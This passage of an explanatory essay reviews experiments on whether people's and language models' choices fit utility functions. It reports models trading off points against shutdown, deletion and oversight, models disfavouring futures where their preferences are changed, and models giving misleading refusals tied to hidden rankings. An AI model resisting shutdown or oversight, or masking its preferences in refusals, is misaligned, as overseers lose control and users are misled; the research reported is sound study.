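### Results from Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (*Who Is (More) Rational?*, 2014) gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices about how to divide points between a red account and a blue one. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The options might include 20 points in blue and 41 in red, or 55.4 in blue and 17.6 in red. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, as fruit prices did for the shopper.

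The participants' average index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random, and these averaged 0.659. The real participants were therefore about two-thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. About 23% had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for counting someone as a utility maximiser.

Some groups were more consistent than others. Scores were 3.3 percentage points lower for participants with low incomes than for those with high incomes, 2.6 points lower for those with low education than for those with high education, 2.4 points lower for women than for men, and 5.1 points lower for older participants than for young ones. Students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, had averaged 0.954 in an earlier, harder laboratory version with 50 choices. Experiments on students alone would therefore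 make people in general look more consistent than they are.

Households whose finances were handled by someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the index also had 15–19% more wealth, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and occupation. Adding measures of risk attitude and conscientiousness hardly changed this. The result suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though the data cannot establish that consistency makes people richer.

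However, it may not measure a general trait of coherence. Of these participants, 624 had also taken part in another experiment on risk, which estimated how often each of them chose at random. The two measures correlated at only 0.18.

### Consistent but unreasonable choices

Passing GARP doesn't require sensible preferences. Someone who put every point in the blue account would score a perfect 1, because a utility function that counts only blue points fits her choices. Yet whenever blue points were more expensive, the red account would have given her more points at the same odds. Choosing blue in those cases violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one shouldn't take a gamble if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some.

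To catch these choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The accounts are equally likely to pay out, so someone who cares only about money and odds should like a choice and its mirror image equally. If the shopper's apples and pears were the two accounts, her second purchase would be the mirror image of her first. Her first purchase alone would then give her a score of 0.8, because she put more into the more expensive account. Adding the mirror images lowered the Dutch average from 0.881 to 0.733.

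*Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to find out which axioms people violate most. Undergraduates at two Californian universities each made 50 choices, this time among three equally likely accounts. Dembo and colleagues computed an efficiency index for each of three increasingly strict requirements.

| What the choices must fit | Students with a perfect score | Students above 0.95 |
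|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Some utility function that respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Violations of independence alone can't explain most of the students' failures to fit expected utility. At the 0.95 threshold, 72% of the students fail to fit any utility function that respects dominance, and only another 12% fit such a function but not expected utility. Most of the theories that followed Allais, including the 1992 version of prospect theory, relax independence but keep the more basic axioms, so they address only a fairly small share of the failures.

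Every student who violated GARP contradicted herself directly on at least one pair of choices, as the shopper did. None had preferences that conflicted only in a circle, like those of the traveller to Memphis. Dembo and colleagues conclude that complete but intransitive preferences can't explain the data. The remaining explanations are errors and incomplete preferences like the violinist's.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalysed three experiments with over 1,000 participants each, including the Dutch one, and found a compatible result for the wider population. People with an index close to 1 varied widely in how well they fit expected utility. The researchers measured this fit by how far a participant's beliefs about the odds would have to be distorted, from one choice to the next, to make expected utility fit. They argue that shrinking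 a budget is the wrong correction because expected utility constrains how a person responds to relative prices, so that someone who dislikes risk puts more into an account as it gets cheaper. By their measure, younger people, people in work and those with higher cognitive ability come closer to expected utility.

### Predicting ten thousand choices

A theory can fail exact tests and still predict well. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared theories by how well they predicted people's choices between two gambles, using 9,831 problems. The largest earlier data set had fewer than 300 problems.

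For each type of theory, the researchers had a neural network learn the best version from about 9,000 problems and then predict people's choices in the rest. For expected utility, the network could learn any utility function over payoffs, but it had to multiply the utilities by the true probabilities and add them up. It then converted the totals into choice probabilities with the logit formula. Less restrictive networks could also distort the probabilities, or combine payoffs and probabilities in any way. The least restrictive could also let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble.

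| Type of theory | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of simple theories | 84.15% |
| Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the best expected utility function achieves most of the unrestricted network's improvement over that. The network is 3.4 percentage points more accurate than expected utility, which removes about 18% of expected utility's errors. Prospect theory achieves about a quarter of that 3.4-point gain. Peterson and colleagues found the largest gain in accuracy when they let the value of a gamble depend on its alternative, which a fixed utility function over gambles does not allow.

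They then looked for what the network was responding to. Letting the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only a little, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot. This led them to the mixture in the table. It contains two utility functions, one of which counts losses more heavily than gains, and two weighting functions, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Features of a problem, such as its largest and smallest payoffs, determine how much each function contributes. People seem to behave roughly like expected utility maximisers on some problems and roughly as prospect theory predicts on others.

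These percentages describe the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than an individual's. A group can also look more coherent than its members because their errors partly cancel out. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to individual participants, its average squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. In both cases, the predicted probability was typically off by about 25 percentage points.

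### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model that predicts a good deal of the human behavior that simpler theories leave unexplained. If human choices were a utility function plus random noise, no model could predict the noise. The researchers made Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, including choices from Peterson and colleagues' problems. Centaur predicts a participant's next response from the instructions and that person's responses so far.

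For participants it had not seen in training, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response the person made, compared with about 57% for specialised psychological models and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that Binz and colleagues compared. It also predicted responses well after some changes to the tasks. When the researchers replaced a story about spaceships in one learning game with one about magic carpets, Centaur still did better than a model designed for that game.

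The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well on data like its training data, but dispute what this shows. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model lacks basic human limitations and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. According to Neuroscience News, researchers who replaced the instructions with "Choose Option A" found that Centaur did not properly process the new instruction. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from patterns in the responses.

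Predicting the next response is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play a slot-machine game alone, feeding its own choices back to it, and reported that its scores and exploration were similar to people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) ran a similar test but found that, unlike people, Centaur did not adapt its exploration to the number of turns left. On a card-sorting test from outside its training data, Centaur also predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model.

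*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests scoring such models on two scales: how closely their output resembles human output, and how well their workings fit what psychologists know about human learning. A model that scores much higher on the first scale than on the second would imitate human behavior well but explain it poorly.

Even if Centaur only mimics people, its advantage, if it holds up, means that some of what a random utility model treats as noise is predictable from things such as what the person has just done. But Centaur predicts choices without ascribing any goals, and most of the specialised models it beat describe learning, memory or categorisation. Its overall lead therefore does not directly measure how far people depart from expected utility.

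### Experience, stakes and the cost of thinking

Defenders of the utility model reply that people choose worse in experiments than they usually do, because the choices are unfamiliar and the sums small. Experience does remove some anomalies. In a 2003 study of people who trade sports cards and memorabilia, the economist John List gave participants one item and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Inexperienced traders seldom swapped, as though owning the item had made it more valuable. Experienced traders swapped close to half the time, as expected if ownership made no difference.

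The stakes in the Dutch experiment were low. A round could pay at most €25 and had only one chance in 25 of counting, so wasting 12% of the budget cost a participant at most 12 cents per round on average. Participants might reasonably have decided that more thought wasn't worth it. However, participants with lower scores also tended to have less household wealth, which depends on decisions with much higher stakes. Carelessness over cents can explain this link only if the same people are also careless with larger sums.

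The economist Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that people have bounded rationality. They lack the time and computing power to compare every option, so they often take the first one that is good enough. Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, turns this into a theory of optimal thinking. It predicts that a person uses the method of choosing, *h*, with the best balance of results and effort:

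$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big( E[\,u(\text{outcome of } h)\,] - \text{cost}(h) \big)$$

Suppose a traveller is looking for a hotel room. Prices for identical rooms are spread evenly between €50 and €150, and checking another website takes time she values at €2. If the best price so far is *r*, another check saves her (*r* − 50)²/200 on average. This saving exceeds €2 until she finds a price below €70, so she should book the first room below that price. If she paid €68 when an identical room cost €52, someone who could see all the prices would conclude that she had failed a test of dominance, even though she had made the best use of her time.

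The same calculation shows why stakes matter. If all the prices were ten times higher and a check still cost €2, she should hold out for a price below about €563. Her cut-off would be 6% of the way up the range of prices, down from 20%. Her apparent errors would shrink relative to the amount at stake.

Any mistake can be explained as optimal by assuming that the person finds thinking effortful enough, so researchers test the theory by working out the best shortcuts in advance. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* used an algorithm to find good shortcuts for a wide range of gambling problems. It then tested the predictions on over 2,300 participants in a task that records which information people look up before they choose, and varied the conditions that determine which shortcuts work best.

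This defence supports the idea that people pursue goals. It predicts when they will make more errors and often what kind, and an observer who allows for the time and effort that thinking takes can still explain a choice by what the person wants. It does not support the claim that people's choices among outcomes fit an expected utility function. The traveller's bookings depend on the order in which she saw the prices, so anyone who wants to learn her preferences from them also needs to know how she searched.

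The defence explains some anomalies poorly. The Allais gambles require no search, and some people stand by their choices after hearing the argument against them. Preference reversals persisted when Grether and Plott had subjects choose between gambles for real money. A defender can say that people are applying shortcuts that serve them well in other situations, but that needs evidence from those situations.

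### Where the approximation works

Expected utility works best for predicting which of two simple gambles most people will take. Peterson and colleagues found that it fell furthest behind the unrestricted network when one gamble was better in every outcome, and when people had to choose between a likely loss and high uncertainty. Adding a fixed probability of error handles the first type of problem well enough. The second is more serious, because the model needs a different utility function for it.

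The approximation gets worse when an observer measures someone's utilities with one kind of question and uses them to predict her answers to another. Suppose the passenger obeys prospect theory exactly, with *α* at 0.88 and *γ* at 0.61. The observer finds that she is indifferent between a sure €400 and a 55% chance of €1,000, and concludes that €400 has a utility of 0.55. If she maximised expected utility, she would also be indifferent between a 10% chance of €400 and a 5.5% chance of €1,000. But she is indifferent between a 10% chance of €400 and a 2.1% chance of €1,000, which is less than half the predicted 5.5%.

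That is probably near the upper end for gambles of this kind, because the weighting curve that Peterson and colleagues' network learned for prospect theory exaggerates small probabilities much less than the curves used in most applications of the theory. It also depends on her reference point staying fixed and on her choosing between the gambles. If the form describes losses or requires her to name a price, even the order of her preferences may change.

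## Do the stated choices of language models fit a utility function?

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they can ask a person. The Dutch participants made 25 choices each, whereas an experiment on a single model can include hundreds of thousands. The main evidence that such choices fit a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 imaginary outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They conclude that language models have coherent preferences, and that coherence increases with model size. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2024 and are several generations old, but later studies have applied related tests to newer models.

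### Turning choices into utilities

The researchers showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and pooled the answers to estimate how often the model picks one outcome over the other. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed close in utility and on outcomes that had so far appeared in few comparisons.

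They then fitted a Thurstonian model. This is a random utility model like the logit, except that each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Suppose discovering a new species has a mean utility of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the kayak has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which equals the gap between the means, so the model should pick the new species Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. The closer such predictions are to the observed frequencies, the better a utility function describes the choices.

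### How the fit changes with capability

Mazeika and colleagues compared several measures of coherence with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence in each choice | 0.80 |
| Frequency of circular preferences (log scale) | −0.79 |
| Error of the fitted utility function | −0.77 |
| Error for lotteries with stated odds | −0.91 |
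| Error for events whose odds the model must estimate | −0.77 |
| Share of free-text answers that name the option with the highest utility | 0.87 |

A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices between the three pairs are circular. In the largest models, below 1% of sets were circular.

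The researchers treat the models' growing confidence as a form of completeness. But the models had to answer "A" or "B", so confident answers do not rule out the preferential gaps that Thornley describes.

For the lottery test, the researchers added gambles such as a 50% chance of $100. They worked out a utility for each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The two figures were closer in more capable models. This is a demanding test, because the utilities of the prizes come from how often the model picks each one, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee that utilities measured this way will predict choices between gambles. The result also held for events with unstated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities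 of wins by particular candidates. However, a model could have a low average error on such tests and still make the choices Allais described.

More capable models also tended to value actions according to what they lead to. In one scenario, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. The more capable the model, the more consistent its utilities for working hard and not working hard were with its utilities for the possible results. This consistency disappeared when unrealistic probabilities replaced the original ones, so the models were probably not just rating how pleasant each phrase sounds.

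### Utilities inside the network and in free text

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside several open models. They gave each model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes on its activations to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probes predicted the model's preferences little better than chance. In one with 70 billion, they were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices.

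The larger networks therefore contain information about how an outcome ranks even when nobody has asked them to compare it with another. But probes cannot establish that a network uses this information to choose. Researchers would have to alter the activations to test this and see whether the choices change.

The free-text test replaced the choice between A and B with open questions, such as which single painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Some of their other answers may have been nearly tied with the top option, but the utilities clearly predict free text less well than they predict forced choices. Both kinds of answer are only statements, so neither shows whether models act on such preferences.

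### Implied exchange rates

A fitted utility function has implications that the model never stated. To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each good *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

"Utility Engineering" looked for quantities of two goods that had equal utility for a model. It concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paper notes that the model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

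Because the curves are logarithmic, a small gap between them can imply a large exchange rate. The utilities in the study ran from about −3 to 3. If two curves both had a slope of 0.3, a gap of 0.69 between them would imply an exchange rate of e^(0.69/0.3), or about ten to one. A slight preference for one phrase over another could therefore look like a shocking moral view.

The study also found that GPT-4o discounts the future hyperbolically. Its choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. The study could not show reversals like those of Ainslie's early riser, because one of the two rewards was always immediate.

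Further training can change a model's preferences. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 41.7% to 79.6%. Larger models tended to give lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, though the researchers say this does not show that current models resist such changes.

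### Making an option better in small steps

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They tested whether a model's preferences carry over to slightly different options. For each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven tiers. For example, a ladder about receiving a generator might run from a poor-quality machine to an excellent one. People reviewed the ladders, and the researchers kept only those for which GPT-5.5 recovered the intended order exactly.

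They then compared every tier with the same 30 outside outcomes, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. For each ladder and outside outcome, this gives seven win rates, *p*₁ to *p*₇, which are the frequencies with which the model picked each tier. If a better generator is worth more, the win rate should never fall from one tier to the next:

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7$$

A curve fails if it drops from 0.50 at the fourth tier to 0.48 at the fifth, even if it rises everywhere else. Each model produced 3,000 curves. In reasoning mode, a model writes out its thinking before it answers. The table gives the share of curves that passed for the models that Ajayi and colleagues ran both with and without this mode.

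| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped in five of the six models, and most in GPT-5.4 Nano. Size did not have a consistent effect. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent, and they warn that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Their sample is smaller than Mazeika and colleagues' and contains few very weak models, so the lack of a trend doesn't directly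 contradict the earlier correlations.

Misunderstanding the ladders does not explain the failures. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning had to choose between two tiers of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99% of the time. It would choose the better generator over the worse one, but it sometimes chose the worse one over a third outcome more often than it chose the better one over that same outcome.

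### How strict the tier test is

The failures probably depend on the exact wording of each option, so repeating the same question cannot average them out. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. If answers varied more between trials, noise could make even a model with a utility function fail this test. Suppose its true win rates at two successive tiers were 50% and 60%. With 20 independent trials at each tier, the observed rate would drop about one time in five. Over six such steps, at least one drop would be likely.

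Most of the falls in win rate were small. On average, a curve that only rises or only falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. An option's tier also helped predict choices the researchers had held back from the analysis. The models clearly responded to the improvements, but not reliably at every step.

The test can also be too lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. A model that prefers every version of a cure for a disease to every kayak should produce a flat curve at 100%, which is coherent. But a model that always picks whichever option is listed first also passes, with a flat curve at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also notably flat curves, so its score doesn't prove that it values each improvement.

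Some failures may also reflect incomplete preferences. The violinist, who can't rank either teaching job against the orchestra, might choose the €40,000 job over the orchestra one time and the orchestra over the €41,000 job another time. Ajayi and colleagues would classify this as intransitive, but neither choice goes against a preference she has. Forced choices can't distinguish incomplete preferences from errors here, just as they couldn't for Dembo and colleagues' students.

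The models had particular trouble with ladders about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. But the final set had only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom, so the difference may come from those ladders rather than their topics.

### Trade-offs over shutdown and deletion

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) studied a narrower set of preferences, about things that might matter to an AI system itself. Eight models played an imaginary game in which a player picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also carries a penalty: shutdown, deletion, human oversight, reduced computing power or restricted capabilities. In the sixth version, picking 2 brings free time. The size of the penalty or reward ranges from 0 to 10, and each model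 answered 50 times at each level.

If a model cares about both points and shutdown, it should give up the third point once the shutdown is long enough. Its choices could change gradually or switch at a threshold. Five of the 48 model-category pairs (10.4%) showed a coherent trade-off, one changing gradually and four switching at a threshold. The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, which matches only the four threshold cases. In one threshold case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points until the chance of deletion reached 50%. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point as soon as there was any chance of deletion. The only gradual case was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities, which is hard to interpret because the instructions defined the scale of that penalty by the length of a shutdown.

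Some of the other 43 pairs are not evidence of incoherence. Mikaelson and colleagues classed 26 of them as showing no trade-off, and in 14 of those the model's choices did not vary with the size of the penalty or reward. The researchers had told the models to maximise points. A model that always picks 3 is following that instruction, and a utility function that counts only points fits its choices perfectly.

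The remaining 17 pairs are labelled "weak", but some of them showed large changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always picking one option to never picking it as the restriction on its capabilities varied, but the change was not steady enough for a higher category. Some of this unsteadiness could be noise, since even a small reversal between two levels disqualifies a pair from the higher categories.

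The researchers also tested whether the models avoided penalties only to protect their chances of earning points later. They repeated the game with 10 answers per level and told the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o became much more sensitive to oversight. The level at which it gave up the extra point half the time fell from about 7.3 to 3.8. If it had been avoiding oversight to earn points in later rounds, its sensitivity should have fallen.

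### Order, wording and context

A utility function can fit a language model's choices well in one context and still change in another. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and four other features. The researchers fitted a logit model to each language model's 240 choices. On a scale from 0 (the features explain nothing) to 1 (they explain every choice), the fit was 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B.

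Gemini's choices implied that access to the hotel's club was worth about HK$850 a night. When Gemini was also given three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the implied value rose tenfold, to far more than the price of any room on offer. An assistant should adapt to its user, so the change is not in itself a contradiction. But utilities measured without information about the user cannot predict what the assistant will choose once it has that information.

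The wording of an option also affected Llama's choices. When Reusens and colleagues removed a clause about the club's breakfasts and cocktails, the value that Llama's choices implied for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Some of that fall is reasonable, because the longer description contained more information, but the researchers warn that hotels could exploit the effect by describing some features at greater length.

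The fitted models also show a bias towards the first option. In the same monetary terms as the other features, being listed first added about HK$100 to an option's value for Gemini and HK$960 for Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, consistently picked the first option regardless of its features. Those two were also in Mazeika and colleagues' sample, so part of the improvement with capability may come from larger models responding more to the options' content and less to their order.

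Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied question format more directly in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that the cultural values that models expressed changed greatly with the format.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, and replaced the answer labels A and B with others. They also placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, which is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable in those two models. But the outcomes included things as different in value as a coffee mug and an asteroid impact, so the correlation could stay high even if many outcomes of similar value changed places.

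### How a good fit can hide these failures

Pooling the answers from both orders makes a bias towards the first option look like indifference. Suppose a language model chooses between a kayak and a coffee mug, and always picks the one listed first. Across both orders, it picks each half the time, so the Thurstonian model gives them the same mean utility and predicts the pooled frequencies perfectly. But someone who knew only the order could predict every answer. If order matters only when two outcomes are close in value, the pooled choices will look like those of an agent with a utility function and some noise. Beresteanu and Rigotti's method suggests that such sensitivity to order could also be a sign that the language model has no ranking of the two options.

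Even with pooling, a model that relied on order for most of its choices would have low average confidence. In *Utility Engineering*, confidence increased with capability, so the larger models must have based more of their choices on the outcomes themselves.

Testing a fixed set of widely different outcomes can miss another kind of instability. Three outcomes drawn at random from the 500 will usually differ a lot in value, so small errors rarely produce circular preferences. The tier test compares options that differ only slightly, and a curve fails if any two of its seven tiers are in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 without reasoning failed on 58.7% of its curves. Seven tiers form 21 pairs, so if each failed curve had just one pair in the wrong order, only 2.8% of all pairs would be in the wrong order. Many of these reversals would not create circular preferences, because a win rate can fall from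 90% to 80% while the model still usually makes the same choice. A model could therefore fail the tier test on most curves and still have very few circular preferences among random outcomes.

The fitted utilities are therefore most reliable for predicting choices between very different outcomes in the format used to fit them. The exchange rates between lives are much less reliable because they depend on small differences in utility between similar descriptions. Most of the reversals in the tier test occurred between such descriptions, and the logarithmic curves turn small differences in utility into large ratios.

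## Do language models act on stable preferences and goals?

A fitted utility function can predict how a language model answers when asked to compare two outcomes. It is less clear whether the preferences in those answers affect how the model behaves on other tasks. Someone who cares more about pandas than cockroaches would probably write a better fundraising letter for pandas. A model with the same stated preference might write equally good letters for both, in which case the preference would be of little use in predicting its behavior.

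### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They began by repeating the method of *Utility Engineering*, in which each model chose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes covered four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about an experiment with the same design, reports some preferences that developers presumably never intended, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan African countries much more than people from Western European ones.

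The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. A model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two versions without being shown the sponsor's offer.

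If a preferred outcome works as an incentive, the essay a model writes for it should usually be better. That essay won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither larger gaps in utility between the two outcomes nor letting the models reason before writing made a difference.

A null result like this could have uninteresting causes, such as tasks that leave no room for better work, judges that can't recognise it, or models that ignore whatever the prompt says about consequences. Zhou and Ackerman therefore varied other parts of the prompt and judged the results in the same way.

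| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model ranks high | Offers an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Adds a plain request for effort | Leaves the request out | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers to fund a harmful cause | Offers nothing | 40.5% |

Asking the models for effort improved their work over an ordinary prompt, which the preferred outcomes failed to do. This rules out a ceiling effect, since it shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect it. Some of the improvement came from length, because the request made the pieces longer and the judges tended to favour longer pieces, but a separate check also found deeper arguments in the essays and more fluent translations. The models wrote worse when winning would have funded harmful causes,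 which shows that they take in the stated consequences.

The effect of harmful causes also limits the conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a consequence can affect a model's work if training has taught the model to respond to it. The worse writing might reflect an aversion to harm or a partly suppressed refusal, although the researchers filtered out open refusals. Ordinary preferences could also have a slight effect, since the 95% confidence interval around 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%.

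In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that models' preferences had small and inconsistent effects on their accuracy in a question-answering task. To measure preferences, they had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible recipients of donations. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, with a prompt explaining that correct answers would help a user win money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. For one of the first two models, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

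Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, such as web search and hacking challenges, but these tests could have missed a small effect. On the general assistant tasks, each model made 1,325 attempts for its five favourite recipients and another 1,325 for its five least favourite. That is too few to distinguish a difference of half a percentage point from chance.

Preferences might also affect how long a model keeps trying. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, models' persistence depends on who will receive the money. A model could give up sooner when working for one cause than for another and still do equally good work on the pieces it finishes, so tests of quality alone could miss the difference.

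### Advice and refusals

Models' preferences predict their behaviour much better when the task requires judging between the options. In conversations separate from those used to measure preferences, Slama and colleagues asked each model which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings implied by this advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' preferences, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

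Whether a model's donation advice matches its stated preferences is a fairly easy test, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. Refusals are more informative, since no one told the models to express a ranking by refusing. All five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The explanations for refusing also changed. In three of the models, 51–61% of refusals involving the least-preferred recipients described the choice as a personal decision for the user, compared with 96–99% for the most-preferred recipients. A user who received such a refusal could not know that it was related to the model's ranking.

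The correlations don't establish that preferences cause the refusals, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge. If a recipient is politically controversial, training could lead a model to rank it low and, separately, to avoid discussing it. The researchers suggest testing for causation in future work by changing the context or the model's activations.

They offer two explanations for why preferences affect advice more than performance. Developers train models heavily to be helpful, and this training may override a preference when a user needs a correct answer. If so, the preference could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text, strong enough to order a list but too weak to direct behaviour. These might remain harmless, or their effects might grow with scale. Zhou and Ackerman's results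 fit both explanations, since their prompts also gave the model a task to perform well.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

Researchers can infer a model's preferences from its decisions under uncertainty instead of asking the model directly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models simplified medical cases, such as judging whether a patient had diabetes. Each model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then found the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions, allowing for logit noise.

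Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the patient is ill with probability *p*, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } 1 - p \qquad \text{rule out: } 4p \qquad \text{defer: } 0.5$$

A decision-maker with these penalties rules out the illness when *p* is below 0.125, diagnoses it when *p* is above 0.5, and defers in between. If a model keeps deferring until *p* reaches 0.8, its decisions imply that a deferral is only a fifth as bad as a false alarm.

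Yamin and colleagues also asked the models which costs they would use. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best choice under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own earlier probability estimate in the decision prompt and fitted the costs to the resulting decisions.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the estimate in the prompt |
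|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

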